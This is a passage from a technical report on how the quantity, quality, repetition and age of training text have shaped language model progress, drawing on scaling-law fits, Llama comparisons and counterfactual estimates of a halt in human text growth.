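The extrapolation is also very long. The largest sample is 15 times the size of the smallest, while the full archive is 24,000 times the size of the largest. Some of the crossing points are themselves projected from runs that ended too early. Most of DCLM-Pool also consists of repeat captures of the same pages, but a small random sample contains few duplicates. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge this difference and don't expect it to change their general conclusion, though it could move the estimate considerably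 in either direction. The figure of 10³⁰ is best read as a sign that removing all filters is a long way off, even if large models would eventually benefit.

### Repeating filtered text

Developers can also keep a strict filter and repeat the remaining text to make up the missing tokens. Patel and Han argue that this would take dozens of epochs and do worse than training on a larger, lower-quality corpus. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that repetition works better than they suggest, at least up to ten epochs. Ten passes over DCLM-Baseline, which keeps the top 10% of RefinedWeb's documents, beat one pass over ten times as much RefinedWeb text at every compute budget they tried.

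This depended on stronger weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters trained on 252 billion tokens, doubling the weight decay raised the average score after ten epochs from 0.489 to 0.523. A single pass over fresh DCLM-Baseline text gave a score of 0.550, so repetition still clearly lowered the score, but by less than switching to worse text did.

The same approach has worked for a language with less text. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that German models trained repeatedly on a small, dense selection kept outperforming models trained on fresh random text well past four epochs. Increasing a billion-parameter model's training from 100 to 200 billion tokens raised its average score by 2.08 points, more than twice the gain for a 350-million-parameter model.

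Fang's and Mohri's results are consistent because they concern different amounts of compute. Fang and colleagues gave each model a fixed training budget, and the unselected corpus was large enough to last throughout training. Mohri and colleagues kept training until more compute stopped helping or they ran out of it. Fang and colleagues expect that if data were much scarcer than compute, repeating RefinedWeb a few times would beat repeating DCLM-Baseline very many times.

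They also found that developers can select and repeat individual documents instead of treating a corpus as one block. When there was plenty of text to choose from, the best method was to take one copy of each of the highest-ranked documents. When the corpus was only about twice the size of the training run, it was better to include more documents and repeat the best ones up to a few times.

### Whether larger models need looser filters

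All of this suggests that the best filter depends on the size of the run, but researchers disagree about how strongly. Mizrahi and colleagues trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of Nemotron-CC by BETR score. The strictest filter was best at low compute, and looser ones took over as compute grew. They fitted the best percentage to keep as

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

This means keeping 4% of the pool at 10²⁰ operations and about 22% at 10²³. The experiments never repeated text, so strict filters running out of tokens can't explain the trend. On the RefinedWeb pool the exponent was only 0.14, so a thousandfold increase in compute would raise the share to keep by a factor of 2.6 instead of 5.6. The results also suggest that model size matters more than training length, since the best filter loosened much more slowly when only training length increased.

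Nait Saada and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the more common kind of quality classifier and saw no clear trend once they allowed for noise. They think Mizrahi's result probably comes from extrapolation. This is partly right, since Mizrahi's largest runs in the scaling study used about 6 × 10²¹ operations, so the figures for 10²³ are extrapolated.

However, Nait Saada's experiments are a weak test of the trend. Their largest reported model has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 120 billion tokens, using about 9 × 10²⁰ operations. Across their range of compute, Mizrahi's formula predicts a rise only from about 2% to 7%, which would be easy to miss in noisy benchmark scores. The two teams also ranked documents differently. Mohri's experiments support the view that larger models benefit from looser filters, but the models in those experiments also had to repeat text. The best filter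 therefore probably loosens with scale, but the exponent could be anywhere from near zero to 0.25.

The difference is large at the frontier. Taken literally, Mizrahi's formula reaches 100% at 4 × 10²⁵ operations, about the compute of Llama 3 405B. This would mean no further filtering of Nemotron-CC, which is already a cleaned corpus. Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a power law may not hold near 100%. With the lower exponent, reaching 100% would take far more compute.

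### When volume matters more than selection

Repeating documents makes it harder to choose a filter for a large training run. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports that conventional scaling laws work well on fresh text but become unreliable when a mixture repeats its best documents.

The top 10% of Nemotron-CC, for example, is 630 billion tokens. A run of 15 trillion tokens would have to go over it 24 times, compared with 2.4 times for the whole corpus. The table estimates what the extra repetition would cost, ignoring any difference in quality. It uses the two main formulas for repeated text and converts the added loss into compute with the corrected Chinchilla constants:

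| Model | Effective-data formula | Lovelace, one coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.008 nats, or 1.2× compute | 0.007 nats, or 1.2× compute |
| 70 billion parameters | 0.008 nats, or 1.5× compute | 0.058 nats, or about 10× compute |

However, Mizrahi and colleagues found that selecting the top 10% of this corpus gave a 1.9× gain with DCLM-Baseline's classifier and a 4.7× gain with BETR. For the smaller model, selection is better under either formula. For the larger one, it is probably better if the effective-data formula is right, but much worse if the overfitting penalty is as large as Lovelace's formula predicts. These estimates are rough because the repetition formulas come from models with at most a few billion parameters, and the gains from selection are based on benchmark scores instead of loss.

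Selection matters more than volume as long as the filtered text lasts for most of the run, as it did in every run of Patel and Han's experiment. Volume becomes more important when a strict filter would leave a large model with only a few distinct tokens per parameter, repeated for dozens of epochs. A developer would then do better to loosen the filter gradually than to remove it, since even by Mohri's estimate, raw web text outperforms filtered text only at about 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs.

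## What the record of released models attributes to data

The experiments on repeated, augmented and swapped text controlled each model's training data, but almost all used small models. Released models are far larger, but their developers changed many things at once. Statistical studies of these models attribute roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the improvement between 2018 and 2021 to growth in token counts. The share was probably higher over the next three years, when token counts rose fastest. It has since fallen, because much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

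### Three generations of Llama

Meta's smallest Llama models stayed about the same size for three generations while their token counts rose fifteenfold. LLaMA 7B (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) was trained on 1 trillion tokens, Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion, and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion.

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, tested the first two generations with the same software. Their results also include the 13-billion-parameter Llama 1, which used nearly as much compute as Llama 2 7B but got there with more parameters instead of more tokens:

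| | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 1 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion |
| Training compute (6ND) | 4.2 × 10²² | 8.4 × 10²² | 7.8 × 10²² |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 35.1 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Common sense | 60.8 | 63.9 | 66.1 |
| World knowledge | 46.2 | 48.9 | 52.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 58.5 | 61.3 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics | 7.0 | 14.6 | 10.9 |
| Code | 14.1 | 16.8 | 18.9 |
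| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 30.3 | 32.6 | 37.0 |
| AGIEval (entrance exams) | 23.9 | 29.3 | 33.9 |
| Average | 34.5 | 39.1 | 41.1 |

Doubling the tokens came with a gain of 4.6 points, about 70% of the 6.6-point gain that came with nearly doubling the parameters. The Chinchilla formula predicts a similar ratio for loss. Doubling the tokens of a 7-billion-parameter model should help about half as much as moving to 13 billion parameters with the corrected constants, and about three-quarters as much with the original ones. The extra tokens could therefore account for most or all of Llama 2's average gain.

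The extra training tokens probably don't explain why the mathematics score more than doubled while most of the others rose by about three points. Meta also cleaned the data more thoroughly, changed the mix of sources, repeated the most factual ones more often, and doubled the length of text the model can read at once. It kept the same tokenizer.

Llama 3 changed much more. Meta's new tokenizer fits 3.94 characters of English into a token, up from 3.17, according to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026). At that rate, 15 trillion of the new tokens would hold 9.3 times as much English text as 2 trillion of the old ones, though there are only 7.5 times as many tokens. Code grew from 4.5% of Llama 1's training data, or about 45 billion tokens, to 17% of Llama 3's, or about 2.6 trillion. *Debugging with Open-Source Large Language Models* (2024) also lists new quality classifiers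 and a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens.

Llama 1 7B solved 10.5% of the programming problems in the benchmark HumanEval, and Llama 3 8B solved 62.2%. Meta had fine-tuned that version of Llama 3 to follow instructions, so post-training explains part of the difference. By the Chinchilla formula, going from 2 to 15 trillion tokens should lower the loss about twice as much as going from 1 to 2 trillion did. Going from 1 to 2 trillion raised the average coding score by less than three points, so going to 15 trillion seems unlikely to have added dozens without the much larger share of code and the fine-tuning.

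Models of similar size trained on the same number of tokens can still score quite differently. Llama 1 65B and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla both trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Llama scored 73.0% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, compared with 64.6% for Chinchilla, but it was about four points behind on MMLU. Meta's team suggested that Llama might have trailed on MMLU because it was trained on only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while DeepMind and Google had used up to 2 terabytes of books. These gaps are as large as the average gain from Llama 1 7B to Llama 2 7B, so comparing the token counts of two developers' models can't show much about how far extra tokens improve a model.

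### Snapshots of a single run

Comparing snapshots from one training run avoids most of these problems, because the architecture and tokenizer stay fixed and the mix of sources usually does too. Llama 1 7B was still improving after a trillion tokens, although the Chinchilla results suggest training a slightly larger model on only about 200 billion. The Llama 2 models' losses were still falling at 2 trillion. OLMo-1B was also still improving at 3 trillion, at least when tested before fine-tuning.

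More text therefore helps a model of fixed size well past the compute-optimal point, but how much it helps is harder to measure. An early snapshot is taken before the learning rate has fallen, so it looks worse than a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Later snapshots have also used more compute, which a developer without the extra text could have used in other ways.

### Dividing the credit statistically

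Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used a much larger sample. They collected about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023, with each model's size, training dataset and loss on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection that consists mainly of newspaper text. They then added time to the Chinchilla formula:

L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a×t) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b×t)

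t is the year of publication, and a and b measure how quickly better methods shrink each term. They left out the constant floor E because they couldn't estimate it precisely from their data. They estimate from the fit that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months.

A larger D lowers the second term of this formula directly, and Ho and colleagues count that as scaling, along with growth in parameters. Better-chosen text has no variable of its own. It lowers the loss for a given D, so it appears in the fit under b, as a gain in data efficiency. A method that learned more from the same text would also appear there, and Ho and colleagues say their model can't separate the two. Their main finding is that 60–95% of the improvement came from scaling, which includes more text, and 5–40% from algorithms, which includes better text.

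To divide the credit further, they used Shapley values, a method from game theory. It adds the changes between two models one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each change lowers the predicted loss. The table starts from a 2018 Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. The last column shows how much the estimate for tokens changed between the first version of the paper and the published one:

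| From the 2018 Transformer to | More parameters | More tokens | Better use of data | More tokens, first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 57% | 38% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-3 | 63% | 30% | 7% | 36% |
| Gopher (2021) | 62% | 25% | 13% | 31% |

Ho and colleagues describe their published shares as illustrative. The shares also cover models only up to Gopher, just before developers began putting much more of their compute into tokens. From GPT-3 to Llama 3 405B, parameters grew 2.3-fold and tokens 52-fold. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the extra parameters lowered the loss by 0.015 nats and the extra tokens by 0.10, so tokens account for 87% of the gain from scale. The original constants give 91%. These percentages exclude gains from better methods and better text. They also don't measure how much worse Llama 3 would have been if token counts had stopped growing, since Meta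 would then have split its compute differently.

### Why the factors are hard to separate

Suppose that every year the leading models had exactly twice the parameters, 2.2 times the tokens and somewhat better methods than the year before. Their loss would fall steadily, and attributing the whole fall to any one of the three would fit the record equally well. Collecting more models that followed the same pattern wouldn't show which explanation was right.

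Some released models depart from the pattern, and any statistical estimate depends on them. Chinchilla is the most useful of these, but DeepMind changed the optimizer as well as the split between parameters and tokens. Because there are few clean cases, the results depend heavily on how researchers set up the fit. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that most of the efficiency gains in his 2024 study appeared to come from better use of data, but that after small changes to the fitting procedure they sometimes appeared to come from better use of parameters instead. The overall rate of progress was much more stable than the breakdown between data and parameters.

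Using the date to stand for the quality of methods is also a problem, because it assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. A company with better methods may also have more compute and more text. Ho reports researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that this overlap could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true progress might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

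### Combining many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid part of this problem by comparing models within a single family. Most benchmarks soon become too easy to measure ability over many years, so they first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place model capability and benchmark difficulty on one scale. A model scores about 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. On this scale, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65.

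They then assumed that capability depends on training compute F as follows:

capability = k × ln F + b

The constant k measures what extra compute is worth, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Within a family such as Llama 2, all the models share a recipe, so b is the same and the differences between them give k. The average over three Llama families was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

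e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6 a year

The estimates are very uncertain, ranging from 1× to 50× a year. The estimate is 5× for Llama 1, 4× for Llama 2 and 20× for Llama 3.1, and the researchers don't know why the Llama 3.1 figure is so much higher.

The Llama families provide weak evidence about the effect of training on more text. All the Llama 2 models trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the Llama 1 models trained on 1 or 1.4 trillion, so nearly all the variation in compute within a family comes from model size. The fit against compute therefore measures the effect of extra parameters and assumes that the same increase in compute from extra tokens would have the same effect.

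### Rebuilding the gains one method at a time

Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took the opposite approach. They measured individual methods in small experiments, extrapolated the results to the compute of 2023 models, and compared the total with the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' halving time implies:

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
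|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older architecture, to Transformers | 352× |
| From Kaplan's split of compute to Chinchilla's | 3.7× |
| All other methods included | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The table leaves out better data selection. Gundlach and colleagues estimated from published comparisons that it contributed at most 3×, but considered that estimate too uncertain to include. The table's total falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and data selection is one of several things that could explain the gap. Even if it explained the whole gap, it would account for only 19% of the gains on a logarithmic scale.

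The size of the gap is uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude of compute. Changing the measured difference between the two architectures' scaling exponents by 25% in either direction gives a total as low as 485× or as high as 35,860×, and the higher total would leave no gap.

The second row counts as an improvement in method, but it required more text, and its benefit grows with scale. At the compute used for Llama 3 405B, Kaplan's split would give a 17-trillion-parameter model trained on only 370 billion tokens. The Chinchilla formula implies that this would take roughly 30 to 80 times as much compute as the optimal split needs to reach the same loss, depending on the constants. An estimate that attributes this gain to algorithms therefore understates how much progress relied on having more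 text available.

### Is algorithmic progress mostly data progress?

The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Epoch AI considers his the best argument for that position. Developers have moved from barely curated web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also spend billions of dollars on data, including work by human experts. Qwen3's architecture is very close to Llama 2's, yet Qwen3 is far more capable. Millidge attributes this mainly to training data that is larger and much better matched to the skills people test.

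His argument is mostly about better data, which matters for judging how much the growth in text contributed. If he is right, much of the progress came from choosing, rewriting and commissioning text, and a developer with a fixed stock of web pages could still have done much of that. Patel and Han's experiment supports him on this point, since a newer corpus helped more than a newer recipe.

The best objection is that Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress from loss on Wikipedia articles and newspaper text. Training on synthetic exam questions does little to help a model predict such text, so it can't explain much of the eight-month halving time. Byrnes (2026) makes this point in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, although he agrees that better data has greatly improved benchmark scores.

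Synthetic data can also make a model seem to need less compute than it did. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Most of the apparent saving exists because someone had already trained the larger model.

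Byrnes's own view is that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have improved training efficiency by perhaps a factor of ten since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost $73, while training GPT-2 cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests this breakdown of the 600-fold saving:

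6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning methods) × 2.5 (software optimization) × 8 (better data) = 600

Excluding hardware, better data accounts for 45% of the remaining gain on a logarithmic scale. GPT-2 trained on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu.

The factor of eight is a guess that nobody has tested by training nanochat on GPT-2's corpus. A commenter on the post argued that Byrnes underrates methods, listing more than a dozen that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested and crediting one new optimizer with a factor of about two. If those gains are real and combine, less of the improvement is due to data. Gundlach and colleagues replied that the methods fall outside their study, which ends in mid-2023.

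The same exchange shows how ambiguous the record is. The commenter pointed out that Gopher used about a tenth of the compute of two families of open models from 2023 to reach the same HellaSwag score, and took this as evidence of better methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher's corpus had 2.1 terabytes of books, about 20 times as much as the corpus that both open families used. Either explanation fits, and no models exist that could distinguish between them.

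Epoch AI thinks better data and scale-dependent methods both matter. Ho thinks that efficiency, including gains from post-training, now improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from 2× to 50×. He takes an estimate of 2.23× a year from an earlier version of Gundlach's study as evidence for scale-dependent methods. He also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale-dependent methods.

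These estimates are inconsistent, as Ho acknowledges. If methods contributed 2.23× of a tenfold annual gain, something else had to contribute 4.5×, which would compound to about 8,000× over six years. Patel and Han measured a gain of 12× from six years of change in the corpus. Their experiment left out post-training, synthetic text and expert-written data, but those would have to be worth a factor of several hundred to account for the difference. It seems more likely that the tenfold figure is too high for most of the period, or that it mainly reflects recent changes in post-training.

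### Gains from outside pretraining

Since late 2024, the leading models have been reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them with reinforcement learning, which reinforces the model's successful attempts at tasks and does not add human text to pretraining.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that their capability scores began rising faster in April 2024. Leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 a year afterwards. Every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. The date of the break is uncertain, and on average the method detects an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that has none. But a separate study of the length of tasks AI systems can complete found a similar speed-up in 2024.

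If the older sources of progress had continued at their previous pace, about half of the progress since April 2024 would have come from something new. Pretraining, including larger models, better methods and more text, would account for at most the other half.

Token growth alone probably accounts for much less. It slowed just as overall progress sped up, from 2.7× a year between GPT-3 and Llama 3 to 1.5× a year between Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A rough estimate of its contribution is k × ln(annual token growth), with k = 0.168:

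| | Before April 2024 | After April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress of leading models, units a year | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Contribution of token growth, units a year | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Share | 47% | 10% |

With the lowest and highest values of k from the three Llama families, the shares are 34–56% before the break and 7–12% after it. The calculation assumes that extra tokens are worth as much as extra parameters. It also combines token counts from models that have published figures and capabilities from leading models, many of which have no published token count. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic kept increasing their token counts quickly after 2024, the share after the break is too low. If token counts grew 3.7× a year, Epoch AI's estimate for language datasets in general, that share would be 32%.

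Other evidence also points to a smaller role for pretraining. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute, though they cost more to run. With k at 0.168, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, or seven months of progress at the faster rate. An analysis in Epoch AI's research list, *AI software progress*, found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model.

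These shares can't simply be subtracted from one another, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model. It can only reinforce successful attempts if the model sometimes succeeds, and Ho thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2. With less text before 2024, developers would have had weaker models to start from, and some later gains that appear unrelated to pretraining text would have been smaller.

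## Estimating the loss had human text stopped growing

If developers had never had more than the 300 billion tokens that GPT-3 trained on, a run with Llama 3 405B's compute would have ended with a loss roughly 0.01 to 0.10 nats higher under published scaling laws, depending mostly on how repeated text is modelled. If the supply had stopped growing in 2024, at 15 trillion tokens, the loss of a 2026 model would have been less than 0.01 nats higher. If people had stopped writing but developers had kept collecting existing text, models would have had nearly as much text to train on but would know little about events after the writing stopped.

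### Assumptions

Llama 3 405B used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 15.6 trillion tokens. The calculation keeps that compute and looks for the best model that a smaller stock of text allows. It assumes that

- the corrected Chinchilla constants hold at this scale, which puts Llama 3's loss 0.075 nats above the floor E (0.044 from limited parameters and 0.031 from limited text)
- the frozen text is as good, token for token, as Llama 3's
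- the developer can choose any model size and number of epochs
- the developer has no synthetic text.

The figure of 300 billion is slightly harsh, because GPT-3 trained on only part of its corpus.

A gap in loss converts into compute as follows. Under the Chinchilla formula, the excess loss of a compute-optimal model, L − E, falls as C^(−0.178). Inverting this gives

compute factor = (excess loss with frozen text / excess loss with fresh text)^5.6

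A factor of 3 means that a developer with unlimited fresh text could have reached the same loss with a third of the compute.

### Llama 3 on GPT-3's text

Processing 15.6 trillion tokens would take 52 passes over 300 billion. By the effective-data formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, these are worth

0.3 × [1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−51/15.39))] = 4.75 trillion fresh tokens

The data term rises from 0.031 to 0.048 nats, so the loss is 0.017 nats higher and the compute factor is 3.1. With Chinchilla's original constants, the loss is 0.029 nats higher.

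A developer could do better by making the model three times larger and training it for 18 epochs, which narrows the gap to 0.010 nats. But this leaves out half of the published law. Muennighoff and colleagues also discount parameters beyond N₀, the compute-optimal size for one pass over the unique text:

N′ = N₀ + N₀ × 5.31 × (1 − e^(−(N/N₀ − 1)/5.31))

For 300 billion tokens, their constants give an N₀ of about 15 billion parameters, so a 405-billion-parameter model is equivalent to one with 96 billion. The gap grows to 0.045 nats. By this law, the 52-epoch run is already within 0.001 nats of the lowest loss achievable on this text with any amount of compute.

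But the evidence for discounting parameters is weak. When Lovelace and colleagues refitted the underlying constants to Muennighoff's own single-epoch runs, the 5.31 rose to 3,294, which effectively removes the discount.

Under Lovelace's overfitting penalty, P × (R − 1) × N/U, training the 405-billion-parameter model for 52 epochs would add 1.6 nats to its loss if P is 0.023, which would ruin the model. The developer would have to train a smaller model for far fewer epochs. The best model size and number of epochs depend on P, which Lovelace and colleagues estimate at 0.023 with ordinary weight decay, 0.0071 with strong weight decay and 0.0029 on Muennighoff's runs.

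The table shows the best run under each law. The last column compares the extra loss with the total fall in loss that the same law predicts from GPT-3 to Llama 3 405B due to larger models and more text. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, that fall is 0.116 nats.

| Law | Best run on 300 billion tokens | Extra loss, nats | Compute factor | Share of the fall since GPT-3 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
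| Effective data, tokens only | 1.2 trillion parameters, 18 epochs | 0.010 | 2 | 8% |
| Effective data, parameters also discounted | 350 billion, 60 epochs | 0.045 | 14 | 34% |
| Penalty, P from Muennighoff's runs | 220 billion, 10 epochs | 0.055 | 22 | 48% |
| No repetition | 21 trillion, 1 epoch | 0.068 | 37 | 59% |
| Penalty, strong weight decay | 175 billion, 6 epochs | 0.073 | 45 | 63% |
| Penalty, ordinary weight decay | 180 billion, 2.5 epochs | 0.098 | 110 | 85% |

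Frontier training compute has grown 4 to 5× a year, so a factor of 2 is about half a year of growth and a factor of 45 is about two and a half years. With strong weight decay, the frozen model would have been slightly better than Chinchilla, which came out in 2022. The frozen model's training run uses only a twentieth of Llama 3's compute, because beyond that point either a larger model or more epochs would raise the predicted loss.

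Chai and Xiong found a similar limit of 5.3 epochs for 500 million unique tokens. It rises only slightly with more text, to 5.6 epochs at 1 billion tokens and 6.1 at 1.5 billion. The last figure comes from the largest model in that set of runs, with 361 million parameters, so the true minimum for that corpus may lie beyond the range tested.

The most optimistic estimate, 0.010 nats, is probably too low because it comes from a law that can't represent overfitting. The estimate from the run without repetition doesn't depend on a law for repeated text, but that run has 70 parameters per token, and Muennighoff's full law implies that nearly all of them would be wasted. The penalty estimates may be too high, since the same formula predicts that Galactica's loss would rise with repetition, and it fell. But the calculation also ignores that strong weight decay raises the loss of a single-epoch run.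 An extra loss of around 0.05 nats is a reasonable middle estimate, though the evidence doesn't rule out either end of the range.

The laws differ even more on whether extra compute could close the gap. Under the law with effective data and no discount on parameters, a developer could match Llama 3's loss with 2.8 times its compute by training a model with about 2.5 trillion parameters for a little over 20 epochs. Under all the other laws in the table, no amount of compute would bring the loss from 300 billion tokens down to Llama 3's.

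### Freezes in 2023 and 2024

A freeze a few years later would have raised the loss much less. With only 1.8 trillion tokens for Llama 3, slightly fewer than the 2 trillion it used for Llama 2, Meta could have trained a 3.5-trillion-parameter model for a single pass. The loss would have been 0.014 nats higher, a compute factor of 2.6. Training a model with about 880 billion parameters for four epochs with strong weight decay would have raised the loss by 0.010 nats, a factor of 2. Without the parameter discount, the effective-data formula gives a best result only 0.001 nats above Llama 3's loss.

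If human text had stopped growing in 2024 at 15 trillion unique tokens, a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, with 33 trillion training tokens, would have needed 2.2 epochs. By the effective-data formula, these are worth 32.3 trillion fresh tokens. The loss would have risen by 0.0002 nats, which is far too little to measure.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a mixture of experts, so the estimated overfitting penalty depends on whether we count its active or total parameters. With ordinary weight decay, Lovelace's one-coefficient formula gives 0.0001 nats for the 49 billion active parameters and 0.003 for all 1.6 trillion. The four-coefficient version gives 0.0006 for the active parameters and 0.06 for the total. If the 0.06 figure were right, DeepSeek could have stopped after one pass over the data, and its loss would have been 0.008 nats higher than with 33 trillion fresh tokens. According to this formula,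 the 2024 freeze could therefore have raised the loss by at most 0.008 nats, equivalent to a compute factor of about 1.5 for a model with 49 billion parameters.

The effects of the two freezes differ so much mainly because the models would have had such different amounts of text relative to their size. Llama 3 405B would have had less than one unique token per parameter after the 2020 freeze. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have had about 300 unique tokens per active parameter after the 2024 freeze, making it much less prone to overfitting.

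### How far larger models could go alone

A developer that doesn't want to repeat text can still enlarge the model. With D fixed at U, the parameter term A/N^α shrinks towards zero as N grows, and the loss approaches

L = E + B/U^β

This is the floor for a single pass over U tokens. The table gives its height above E:

| Unique tokens | Corrected constants, nats | Original constants, nats |
|---|---|---|
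| 300 billion | 0.132 | 0.221 |
| 1.8 trillion | 0.069 | 0.132 |
| 15 trillion | 0.032 | 0.072 |
| 300 trillion | 0.011 | 0.031 |

With the corrected constants, Llama 3's loss is 0.075 nats above E. In a single pass over its training data, no model of any size could match that loss with fewer than about 1.4 trillion tokens.

The formula also shows how much a developer could gain by approaching the floor. For a model of compute-optimal size, α × A/N^α equals β × B/U^β, so the parameter term is β/α times the data term. The excess loss is then

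(1 + β/α) × B/U^β = 2.05 × B/U^β

An infinitely large model removes the parameter term and divides the excess loss by 2.05. Achieving the same reduction with unlimited text would take 2.05^5.6, or about 56, times the compute. This factor does not depend on A, B or U, so it is the same for any stock of text. With the original constants, it is 51.

If the amount of text is fixed and all the added compute goes into a larger model, 100 times the compute gives the same improvement as 19 times would with unlimited text, and 1,000 times gives the same improvement as 34 times would.

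Villalobos and colleagues made the same kind of estimate for a developer that has used up the whole effective stock, with training data fixed at 300 trillion tokens. They found that larger models could provide the equivalent of up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling, but would require two to three orders of magnitude more compute. They expect progress to continue this way for another three to six years, slowing before it levels off.

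For that to work, very large models must keep learning more from the same text. If Muennighoff's discount on parameters is right, the gain from enlarging the model is equivalent to at most 4.7 times the compute, and the plateau would come much sooner. The compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens would have about 22 trillion parameters and need 1,000 times Llama 3's compute, so no one has tested either prediction directly.

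### If people stopped writing

If people had stopped writing but developers had kept collecting older text, the shortage would have been much milder.

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the web grows by up to 10% a year. At that rate, if growth had stopped at the end of 2020, the web would be 44% smaller at the end of 2026 than it would otherwise have been. Their estimate of 60 to 100 trillion distinct usable tokens would fall to 34 to 56 trillion at the lowest, still enough for the 33 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The lower estimate of 38 trillion implied by *Nemotron-CC* would fall to about 21 trillion, so DeepSeek would have needed about one and a half passes over the data, with almost no effect on the loss.

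These formulas, however, describe loss on text about as old as the training text. A model trained on a corpus that ends in 2020 might still predict other writing from 2020 well but contain no information about an election in 2024. More passes over the corpus or more parameters can't supply that information.

### How the age of text affects a model

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) directly measured the effect of the training text's age. They built four versions of the web corpus C4, with text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples from particular years and tested them on five tasks involving news, Twitter posts and scientific papers.

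Each year of separation between the pretraining text and the test lowered scores by 0.41 points on average. The effect was largest on the two news tasks, at 0.59 and 0.73 points, and ranged from 0.23 to 0.28 on the other three tasks. Fine-tuning on examples from the same period as the test did not remove it. If the effect stayed linear, a corpus six years out of date would lower scores by about 2.5 points.

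Scores fell faster when the test was newer than the pretraining text, as it would be after a freeze, than when it was older. The effect was much smaller in a model with 20 million parameters, at 0.08 points a year. Larger models may learn more of the differences between periods, though two sizes are too few to show how the effect grows with model size.

More recent corpora show a similar pattern. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on 8.2 billion tokens for each year of text in FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC. They tested every model on every year and compared its loss with that of the model trained on the test year. The gap grew steadily with the distance between the training and test years, and it was again larger when a model trained on older text was tested on newer text.

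Not all of this reflects new human knowledge. Thomas and colleagues trace the sharpest change, in 2017, to Common Crawl's decision to follow links from a list of a million popular websites, which doubled or tripled the number of sites in the corpora. Text that looks machine-written also became much more common after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. But the long-term drift began well before then, and the corpora's quality scores mostly stayed steady.

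Newer material isn't always harder for a model. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020 and on predicting citations in papers from 2012 to 2025. Scores rose for later news articles but fell for later papers.

There is also evidence that newer pretraining text doesn't help much on some tasks. *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (2024) used social media posts to compare existing models whose pretraining text covered the test period with models whose text did not. If newer pretraining text could replace labelled examples from the test period, the models that had it should have gained less from those examples. Their average gains were about the same as the other models' on two tasks that involve names (3.5 compared with 3.8, and 2.1 compared with 1.9) and larger on classifying topics (2.0 compared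 with 0.6). The models differed in many ways besides the age of their text, so Longpre's controlled comparison is stronger evidence. Still, the effect of age clearly depends on the task. Recognizing that a word is a name may take less current knowledge than answering a question about the person.

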